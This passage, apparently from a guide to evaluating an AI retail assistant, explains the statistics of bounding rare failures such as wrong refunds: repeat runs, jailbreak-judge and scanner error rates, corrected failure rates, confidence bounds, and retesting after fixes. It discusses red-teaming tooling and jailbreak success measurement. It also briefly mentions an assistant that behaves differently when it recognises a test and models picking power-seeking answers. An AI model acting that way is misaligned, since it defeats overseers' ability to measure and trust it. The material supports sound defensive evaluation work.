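Suppose the retailer can make 3,000 runs. It could send 3,000 different requests once each, or 300 requests ten times each. Mustahsan and colleagues show why sending more different requests is better for estimating the average failure rate.

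Results vary for two reasons. Some inputs are harder than others, and the same input gives different results on different runs. Call the first variance *B*, for between inputs, and the second *W*, for within an input. With *n* inputs and *T* runs of each, the variance of the estimated average is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nT*)

The budget fixes the total number of runs, *nT*, so the second term stays the same however the tester divides the runs among inputs. The first term shrinks only when *n* grows. In an example with 400 runs and *B* five times as large as *W*, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 68% lower with 100 inputs run four times each than with ten inputs run 40 times each.

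The same formula shows how much the repeats are worth. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is *B*/(*B* + *W*), the share of all the variation that comes from differences between inputs. It also measures how alike two runs of the same input tend to be. The *nT* runs carry as much information about the average as

*nT* / [1 + (*T* − 1)*ρ*]

independent trials. If *ρ* is 0.5, which is an assumption here, 300 inputs with ten runs each are worth 3,000/5.5, or about 545. The 2,700 extra runs have added the equivalent of only 245 new requests. Even with unlimited repeats, the total could never exceed 600.

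Mustahsan and colleagues measured the correlation by running several agents, most of them 64 times per question, on two benchmarks. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which has general assistant tasks, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. At 0.30, the retailer's 3,000 runs would be equivalent to about 810 independent trials, and at 0.77, to about 380.

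Those values describe how often agents answer difficult questions correctly, and they may be a poor guide to rare refund errors. Suppose the overall failure rate is 1%. If every request fails on 1% of runs, *ρ* is 0 and a repeat is as useful as a new request. If 1% of requests always fail and the rest never do, *ρ* is 1 and repeats add nothing. A small pilot could estimate the correlation for common failures, but it would probably record too few rare failures, if any, to estimate theirs. The retailer's template avoids this problem by using a random sample of 3,000 different requests, run once each, which counts as 3,000 trials whatever the correlation is.

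Testers still need repeats to check a fix for a known attack and to learn how often one message works for a fraudster who can resend it. Repeats also help a developer decide what to repair, because a message that causes a failure every time points to a gap in the rules, while one that causes a failure only occasionally may need a check outside the model. For a library of 300 probes, a reasonable plan might be to run each one five times, then run the twenty that matter most 300 times each. The tester should choose those twenty in advance or report the two stages separately, because adding runs only where failures have already appeared would distort the overall rate.

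### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

How much evidence ten runs of 300 probes provide also depends on the question they are meant to answer. AI 800-3, NIST's February 2026 report on statistical models, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar items. For the retailer, the test's items are these 300 probes, and the wider population is all the messages that somebody might have written instead.

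Repeats can make the estimate of the first quantity as precise as the tester likes, but they soon stop improving the estimate of the second. The table gives standard errors assuming 300 probes, a failure rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5.

| Runs per probe | Standard error for these 300 probes | Standard error for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 percentage points | 1.7 percentage points |
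| 10 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Running each probe 100 times would show the tester almost exactly how the assistant performs on the library, but would add little to what the tester knows about its performance on other messages. The figures in the last column also depend on the 300 probes being a random sample of the wider population, which is rarely true of a handwritten library.

NIST, which analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If one vendor's assistant beats another's on the same 300 probes, the difference may be real for those probes, yet the retailer can infer little from it about the next 300.

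NIST also recommends a more elaborate analysis, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. It gives narrower margins of error when its assumptions hold, and it separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Averages alone would hide this distinction in two tasks from a reasoning benchmark, because the models averaged about 83% on both. On problems about logical validity, the models' results varied more between runs of the same question and less between questions than they did on word problems about tables.

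### Measures of reliability for agents

For agents, repeated runs can also measure consistency, which is a property in its own right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* defines outcome consistency for a task as

(2*q* − 1)²

where *q* is the share of runs that succeed, and then averages it over all tasks. An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five, because both are predictable. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. With so few runs the measure is slightly generous: an agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true score of 0 but will average 0.2 over many tasks.

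How a report combines the runs matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose the assistant handles a request correctly 90% of the time. It will almost certainly succeed at least once in five runs (a measure called pass@5), but it will succeed in all five only 59% of the time. If the report takes a majority vote over the five runs, the request will pass about 99% of the time. For a shop where many customers make the same request, the figure for all five runs is the most relevant.

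*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* applied twelve measures of reliability to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where possible. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose considerably.

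The models performed well when the researchers made tools fail on purpose, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run, but in varying order. For the retailer, a change in order can turn a correct refund into a violation, because the assistant has to verify the customer before it looks up the purchase.

These results come from two benchmarks with one agent design for each, and running the agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The researchers also keep safety out of the overall score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

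*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates whether a run succeeds from how well a successful run scores. It computes the correlation between repeated runs both for all runs and for successful runs alone. It also warns against pooling raw scores from different tasks, because differences between the tasks inflate the correlation. Combining easy delivery questions with difficult refund disputes could have this effect. For systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds tests of recoverability and governability. For example, the retailer can often reverse a wrong refund but cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

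## From scored outputs to a bound on the failure rate

After the runs, a person or a program has to decide which conversations failed. Every figure in the final report depends on those decisions, and detectors' error rates are often larger than the failure rates that matter to the retailer.

### Ways to score a reply

The table shows how five kinds of detector would look for an unauthorised refund.

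| Detector | What it does | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Searches the reply for phrases such as "refund issued" | Misses "your money is on its way"; flags "no refund issued" |
| Trained classifier | Compares the reply with labelled examples from its training | Misjudges replies unlike those examples |
| Language model judge | Reads the conversation and the returns policy, then gives a verdict | Accepts the assistant's false report of a refund |
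| Human reviewer | Does the same, more slowly | Overlooks a detail in the fortieth transcript of the day |
| State check | Compares the payment record with the order and the policy | Misses harm that leaves no record there, such as a disclosed address |

Early studies of jailbreaks mostly used keyword rules. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that these rules counted an attack as a success unless the reply began with a known refusal phrase. But a reply can begin differently and still give the attacker nothing useful. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword rule with a GPT-4 judge on 100 replies that three experts had labelled. Each missed 13.2% of the successful attacks. The keyword rule also counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes, about 33 of 62, while GPT-4 did so for 4.8%, or three.

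Keyword rules work much better when the tester chooses the words. If the test shop has an invented customer who lives at 14 Quillfeather Lane, a reply to anyone else that contains that street name is almost certainly a leak. The rule would still miss a reply that described the address differently, such as "the lane behind the station".

Classifiers for toxic text are usually a poor way to judge whether an attack succeeded. A rude reply may give the attacker nothing, while a neutral or polite one can provide harmful help or confirm a forbidden refund.

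For refunds, the state check is clearly the best of the five because it depends on whether money moved, not on what the assistant wrote. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) point out in *Catching One in Five* that such a check avoids the problem of a judge overlooking failures, but cannot show where in the conversation the agent went wrong. A tester with only the chat window can use only the other four.

### How often detectors are wrong

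Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) made an early hands-on comparison of AI scanners in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. They ran four open-source tools (garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval) against four models, with about 5,000 prompts in all. To check the detectors, they labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand. Garak had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, 37% for one category of attack on one model. PyRIT, which uses a language model as its judge, was the most reliable.

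Some of the mistakes were trivial. One garak detector looked for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful attack because the model had left out the colon. A Giskard rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although it appeared in a reply that agreed to produce unethical content. Another reply refused under one heading and gave the forbidden advice under the next. A PyRIT judge recognised the advice but recorded a refusal because part of the reply was one.

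On Cohere's Command R model, the four scanners reported jailbreak success rates of 73%, 57%, 51% and 8%. They used different attacks as well as different detectors, so the spread does not measure detector error alone. But a buyer who saw only one report could not have known how much its figure depended on the choice of scanner. The researchers also left ambiguous replies out of their labelled set, so error rates in ordinary use were probably higher than those measured.

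Those scanners dated from late 2024, but later work on garak found similar problems. Erez and colleagues scored about 23,000 replies from three models twice, once with the default detectors of garak 0.13.2, which are mostly string rules, and once with a general-purpose language model judge. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement does not show which detector is wrong, so the researchers had another language model check the replies independently. Replacing the default detectors in the unstable categories raised accuracy, as measured against that model's verdicts, from 72% to 89%.

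Using one language model to check another is risky if both make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published judges with human labels and found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. On average, the judges did little better than chance. However, the sample contained only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore understates how accurate the judges would be on unfiltered replies.

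But difficult samples like this do arise in practice. An attacker program that generates thousands of replies and keeps any that the judge flags will collect the judge's mistakes. In one of the study's comparisons, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before the researchers accounted for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards.

Mu's comparison of six evaluators is more encouraging. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with human labels on 92% of one set of replies and 95% of another. The results also show that accuracy can overstate how well a detector works. The judge from JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, classified 85.5% of 330 replies correctly. Only 73 of those replies were successful attacks, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time.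 Of the replies the judge flagged, 64.7% were successful attacks. Those percentages imply that it flagged 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successful attacks.

Some designers accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms. For FAR.AI's public ranking of AI models, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if three language model evaluators all scored it above a threshold. On 600 attempts that people had labelled, this method wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The trade seems reasonable for a ranking that accuses named companies of weak safeguards, but it makes a finding of no successful attacks less reassuring. The evaluators missed a third of the successful attacks in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity, so a detector's error rates on one kind of test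 may be a poor guide to those on another.

### A judge whose findings went nowhere

Zhang and colleagues studied a system much closer to the retailer's assistant. Their company runs an agent that takes food and drink orders, and a language model judge scored each test conversation. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automated pass-or-fail check flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

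The judge had flagged many such problems. Across 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where a customer confirms an order. But its scoring sheet had only three headings: intent, brand voice and personalization. It scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke one of a few fixed rules.

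These figures come from a single product, and the test conversations deliberately included many awkward situations, such as a customer who mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms the order anyway, so the percentages will differ elsewhere. The retailer should test the whole path from a wrong refund to its entry in the report, because even a capable judge doesn't help if its output isn't connected to the verdict.

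The human labels used as the reference in most of these comparisons are also imperfect. When two people independently read the same 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both flagged. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one reader had missed a real defect.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If the tester knows how often a detector errs, some arithmetic can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. Call them *Se* and *Sp*, and let *θ* be the true failure rate. The flagged share *f* combines real failures that the detector caught with acceptable conversations that it wrongly flagged:

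*f* = *θ* *Se* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read, which subtracts the false positive rate from the flagged share and divides the result by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

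Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6% of the assistant's conversations. The estimated true failure rate is (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 1.3%. In 10,000 conversations, that would mean about 133 real failures, of which the detector would have caught about 107. The other 493 of the 600 flagged conversations would be false alarms.

Most flags are false alarms because acceptable conversations vastly outnumber failures. Even if the assistant never failed, this detector would flag 5% of its conversations. FAR.AI's stricter combination would raise fewer false alarms, but still too many. If its error rates carried over to the retailer and one conversation in 2,000 ended in a wrong refund, a test of 3,000 conversations would produce about 69 false alarms and one correct detection.

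A small error in the specificity also changes the corrected estimate a lot. If the detector's specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the same 6% of hits would imply no failures. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the detector. Suppose the tester had measured the 80% sensitivity on 200 known failures and the 95% specificity on 200 known acceptable conversations. With 3,000 test conversations, their formula gives an interval from 0 to about 5%. Running a million conversations would lower the upper end only to about 4.7%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from measuring the specificity on just 200 conversations.

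*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. This happens when a judge performs near chance level and flags good and bad conversations at almost the same rate.

For rare failures, having people check every hit is usually better. Two employees could review 180 flagged conversations in a day or two, and if they discard all the false alarms, only the detector's misses still need to be corrected for. The retailer's template already requires this review.

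The formula also fails when the detector flags nothing. For the detector above, it would give an impossible failure rate of −6.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that flags nothing cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. This is right for their check, which could not detect most failures, but too strong for a detector that the tester has tried on known failures, because the absence of flags is then evidence about the failure rate.

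### The bound after a clean test

Suppose the tester runs *n* independent conversations, each with the same probability *p* of failure, and a perfect detector finds none. As with repeated runs of one message, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean result would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

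(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives the 95% upper confidence bound

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. The retailer's template therefore requires 3,000 clean conversations to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 wrong refunds a month.

The 1,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast. The assistant may be issuing ten wrong refunds a month or none, and the test would very probably have found no failures in either case. The 95% describes the method. If many testers used it, at most 5% of their tests would give a bound below the true failure rate.

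According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), safety software needs about 3/*p* clean trials for 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* for 99%. The table gives the exact numbers (rounded in the last row) and the failures that each bound would still allow the retailer.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean conversations, 95% confidence | Clean conversations, 99% confidence | Failures a month still allowed |
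|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 10,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 100 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 1 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more conversations, while each tenfold reduction in the claimed failure rate takes ten times as many.

### Missed failures and imperfect results

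If the detector misses 20% of failures, a conversation both fails and gets flagged with probability 0.8*p*. After 3,000 conversations without a flagged failure, the tester can bound 0.8*p* at 0.1%, so the bound on *p* is 0.125%, or 1,250 wrong refunds a month. To bring that bound back to 0.1%, the retailer would need about 3,750 conversations.

The 20% figure needs evidence to support it. In the template, employees also read 200 randomly chosen conversations that the script did not flag. If they find no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1.5% of the unflagged conversations contain one. That limit is fifteen times the rate in the retailer's claim, so the check would reveal a badly broken script but cannot establish the script's sensitivity.

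A better method is to plant failures. The tester could enter 200 forbidden refunds in the test shop's records, in as many varieties as possible, and count how many the script flags. If it flags 160, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 74%. Allowing for both uncertainties, with the 5% chance of error split equally between them, raises the bound on wrong refunds from 0.125% to about 0.17%. Planted failures may also be easier to detect than natural ones, in which case even this bound is too low.

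When a test finds some failures, the same reasoning gives an exact bound. With *k* failures in *n* conversations, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer is 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* conversations fail. Statistical software solves for the bound, usually under the name Clopper–Pearson. The results below are for the retailer and assume a perfect detector.

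| Failures in 3,000 conversations | 95% upper bound | Total conversations that would support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | About 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.26% | About 7,800 |
| 5 | 0.35% | About 10,500 |

A report can also give a two-sided interval. For three failures, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. Its upper end is higher than the table's 0.26% because the interval splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends.

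The tester has to choose the number of conversations in advance, because extending the test after a failure gives the assistant a second chance to pass. For example, a tester might run 3,000 conversations, find one failure, and extend the test to 4,700 in the hope that no more turn up. An assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass at one of these two stages about 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is closer to 92% than 95%. A plan that allows extensions needs stricter limits from the start.

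### What a prior adds

Bayesian methods use probability to express how confident a person is about the unknown failure rate. The tester states a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. This produces the kind of statement most readers want, such as "there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%".

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, use a Beta prior, which makes the updating very simple. Its density is proportional to

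*p*ᵃ⁻¹ (1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹

where the tester chooses *a* and *b*. After *r* failures in *n* trials, the updated distribution is another Beta, with *a* + *r* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *r* in place of *b*. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the prior is uniform, so every failure rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally likely. The uniform prior leads to almost the same test as the confidence bound and requires exactly one fewer trial, 4,602 instead of 4,603 for a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 99%.

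With *a* = 1, a larger *b* makes the prior more optimistic, and each extra unit has the same effect as one more clean conversation. There is a 95% probability that the true failure rate is below the value in the table.

| Prior | Before the test | After 3,000 clean conversations |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1 (uniform) | 95% | 0.100% |
| *b* = 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.075% |
| *b* = 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.023% |

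With the last prior, the vendor could have claimed a rate below 0.1% before running any test conversations. That may be legitimate if, for example, an earlier version handled 10,000 audited conversations without a wrong refund and little has changed since. If the prior reflects only the vendor's confidence, the retailer is relying mostly on the vendor's opinion. A report should therefore also show the result under a uniform prior.

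The Bayesian approach can also predict future failures directly. Littlewood and Wright argue that confidence in a low failure rate is not what people really want to know, which is whether the system will work through some period of use. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the next *m* conversations will all be clean after *n* clean ones is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, after a test of 3,000 conversations with no failures, the chance that the next 3,000 will also have none is about 50%. The chance of no failures in a month of a million conversations is 0.3%. A reader who hears "no failures in 3,000 conversations" would probably guess much higher. The uniform prior is pessimistic for carefully built software, but any better figure would have to rest in large part on evidence other than this test.

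### How far testing can go

Butler and Finelli considered much more demanding requirements in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example was a system, such as flight control, that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. They calculated how long a test would have to run, on average, before one failure occurred.

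| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought ten copies was about the most anyone could afford for such expensive systems. These durations are also minimums, because waiting for a single failure gives only a very rough estimate.

Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could save time by extrapolating from the progress of their repairs. They fitted a trend to data on a program whose failure probability had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% per input as programmers removed bugs. Projecting the trend forward, they estimated that the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

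Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. According to the summary in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), they found that nobody can confirm that a software-based system has met an extremely high numerical reliability target.

Many useful claims are far less demanding. Butler and Finelli concede that testing can establish even very low failure rates if a system rarely receives inputs and each test is quick. At a tenth of a second per test, testing a system against their billion-to-one requirement would take 16 days if it received one input a month, though they doubt that many real systems meet these conditions.

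The retailer's assistant is in between. Testers can run many conversations in parallel, but the assistant handles one every 2.6 seconds in normal use. To show with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one wrong refund a month on average, testers would need three million conversations without a wrong refund, which is three months of its normal traffic. For any system, showing at the same confidence that it averages fewer than one failure per period takes about three periods' worth of trials without a failure.

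If running and scoring a simulated conversation costs 20 cents, supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 costs $600. A bound of 1 in 10,000 costs $6,000, and 1 in a million costs $600,000. For refunds of $40, the $6,000 bound is probably worth buying and the $600,000 one is not. Claims about leaked data cost more to support if people have to read the transcripts.

Even a nuclear reactor's software may need to meet only a moderate reliability target. Littlewood and Wright describe a reactor shutdown system that had to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which 5,000 simulated demands could test. The target was this modest because other defences backed up the software, including a simple secondary system that used no software. For the retailer, a refund limit enforced in ordinary code could be a similar backup.

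### Testing again after a fix

Suppose the assistant issues a wrong refund in conversation 1,000 of the planned 3,000, and the vendor changes the system prompt to prevent it. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change restarts the count unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data. Here, the 999 clean conversations tested the assistant with the old prompt, and the new prompt is part of the input to every conversation. Fixing the only known fault therefore doesn't by itself justify running only 2,000 more.

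A plain restart can still be too lenient, as Littlewood and Wright show, because it ignores the earlier failures. If a vendor tries to fix each failure and then repeats the same test, even a system that never improves will eventually pass. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through a test of 3,000 cases without a failure. Over ten rounds of fixes that don't lower that rate, the chance of at least one pass is 40%.

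Their alternative keeps the failure in the record. For the reactor system, where the target is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, the first test requires 4,602 demands without a failure. If one fails, the total required rises to 6,635 demands, regardless of when the failure occurred. The table shows the effect on the next test.

| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands required after the fix |
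|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

The second test is longer than the first if the failure came early, and shorter if it came late. It can be shorter because the old version's runs without failure count as evidence about the fixed version, which is reasonable only if the fix did no harm. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that they make no allowance for a fix that introduces a new fault.

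With a language model, that risk seems too large to ignore. A sentence added to stop late refunds may make the assistant more willing to grant other exceptions. For changes to the model or prompt, the retailer could reasonably combine the two rules and require at least 3,000 new conversations, or more if the first failure came early. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the required total to about 4,700, so a failure in conversation 1,000 would require about 3,700 more.

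A fix in ordinary code can justify keeping the earlier runs. Suppose the vendor leaves the model unchanged and adds a check to the refund tool that blocks every refund after 30 days. The check would not have changed any conversation in which the assistant behaved correctly. If a blocked assistant has no other way to pay the customer, the new failure rate cannot exceed the old one. One failure in 3,000 conversations with the old version would still support a bound of 0.16% for the new one. The retailer could not lower this to 0.1% by discarding the failure, because other, equally rare faults may remain.

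### What the bound assumes

Daniels and Tudor object to this way of reasoning about software. They argue that a machine part wears out at random, but a program is either right or wrong for a given input and will fail every time those exact circumstances recur. The usual answer is that the inputs arrive unpredictably. The objection is weaker still for a language model, because its replies vary even when the input stays the same. But their more specific objections also apply to language models, because each concerns an assumption in the formula.

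The formula assumes independent trials. Repeated runs of one input are correlated, and so are conversations that affect each other through stored data. Daniels and Tudor describe a program whose counter overflows after 65,535 runs, so it passes all of those runs and fails on the next. Resetting the test shop before each conversation makes the trials closer to independent, but it hides any failure that builds up over weeks of use, for example in an assistant that remembers returning customers.

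It also assumes a fixed system in fixed surroundings. If the supplier updates the model halfway through the test, the 3,000 conversations come from two different assistants. The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. Daniels and Tudor point out that a program which mishandles 29 February could run without a failure from March 2016 to 28 February 2020 and fail the next day. Similarly, an assistant that miscounts a 30-day returns period across the New Year would pass a test in the second week of December.

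Ladkin and Littlewood require a perfect detector, one that misses no failures and raises no false alarms. The corrections above relax this requirement, but only if the tester has measured the detector's error rates on conversations like those in the test.

Finally, the tested inputs have to represent actual use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future distribution of inputs must be identical to the tested one, not merely similar. They describe critical software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs can switch on. If that combination never occurs in the test but occasionally occurs in service, the software will fail at a rate that the test did not reveal. No shop's customers will send exactly the same mix of messages two months running, so the retailer's 0.1% bound strictly applies only to November's mix.

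## What results say about untested inputs

Hardly any of the messages that the retailer's customers send in December will match a test message word for word. How much the tester can infer about the new messages depends on how they differ from the test messages. If customers keep asking for the same sorts of things in the same proportions, the tester can use statistical methods to infer a fair amount. If the mix of requests changes, the tester may be able to infer very little, and there is now a theorem about how little. If the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a perfect sample can mislead.

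### Forecasting the worst request among many

Scoring each conversation as a pass or a fail discards information. Two refund requests may both pass, although one would cause a wrong refund once in a billion runs and the other once in 200. If a test includes a request like the second, a larger sample would probably contain something worse. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to predict how bad the worst query will be in a deployment much larger than the test.

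The tester starts with a random sample of queries from the same distribution as the deployment, say 1,000 refund requests, and estimates the elicitation probability *p* of each. The next step converts every *p* into a score that rises with it:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The tester takes the ten highest scores and notes what share *S* of the sample scored at least as high, which is 1 in 1,000 for the top score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on. Far enough into the tail, the logarithm of this share should fall in a straight line as the score rises:

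log *S* = *aψ* + *b*

A standard line fit through the ten points gives *a* and *b*. The worst of *n* future queries should score at about the level that a fraction 1/*n* of the distribution exceeds, so the tester sets *S* to 1/*n*, solves for *ψ* and converts the answer back into a probability.

Suppose that, on the line, the tenth-worst of the 1,000 requests produces a wrong refund once in 10,000 runs (10⁻⁴) and the worst does so once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent shrinks from −4 to −3, or to three quarters of its size. Because the line is straight, it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests.

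| Number of requests | Forecast for the worst request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.1% of runs fail |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The retailer gets about 80,000 refund requests a month, so it should expect to get one that works nearly 2% of the time. A single run of the 1,000 test requests would have shown no sign of this.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, allows three shapes of tail, and Jones and colleagues chose one of them, the Gumbel, partly by analogy with the way language models improve with training. The line also fails if the danger is unrelated to the ten worst requests in the sample. For example, ten slightly risky requests for a late refund don't help predict a strange string of characters that works nine times out of ten.

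To test the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a version of Claude without the usual refusals. They made forecasts from small random subsets and compared them with the results from larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts of the worst query were that close.

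The estimates were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave estimates that were too low 72% of the time.

The average error across those worst-query forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least about 3.5 on average, a factor of roughly 3,000. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so a forecast could be wrong by that factor and still be close in absolute terms. But if a retailer multiplies the forecast by a million conversations, the result will be wrong by the same factor.

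Most of the results also rest on the model's token probabilities, which a black-box tester doesn't have. The researchers usually used these to calculate, in a single pass through the model, the probability that it would write one particular harmful sentence or one key word within it. The key-word measure also assumes that the attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply.

A third measure requires only outputs. The researchers sampled 100 replies to each query, or 500 where failures were rare, and counted how many contained the key word. In this smaller experiment, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

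The retailer's tester could use that version, but it is expensive. Even 300 runs of each of 1,000 requests would cost $60,000 at 20 cents a run, and 300 runs of a request that fails once in 1,000 will usually show no failure. Ordinary repetition is therefore practical only when the worst requests in the sample already fail on about 1% of runs. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping queries that are clearly not among the ten worst. The importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used would save far more, but it requires access to the model's weights.

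The retailer probably cares less about the single worst request than about whether any of the month's requests will go wrong. With one run of each, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If 80,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a wrong refund, the chance of at least one wrong refund is 55%. Forecasts of this kind of combined risk based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

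The method also works on system prompts. A vendor that sells one assistant to thousands of shops, each with its own system prompt, might want to know whether any of those prompts will bring out bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to pick a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that gains it power, under the worst prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test had yet raised the probability of a misaligned answer above 50%, which is when a vendor would most want a forecast. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

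All these experiments extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude. Their later queries come from the same source as the earlier ones, so they don't test extrapolation to an attacker who learns from each refusal.

### Failure types that nobody has seen yet

A different method helps when a test has found many kinds of failure and the tester wonders how many remain. Suppose the retailer looks for mistakes of every sort, including misquoted policies and wrong delivery dates, in 2,000 randomly drawn conversations. The tester sorts the mistakes into types and finds that 12 of the types turned up only once. The chance that the next conversation shows a type not yet on the list is then about

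12 / 2,000 = 0.6%

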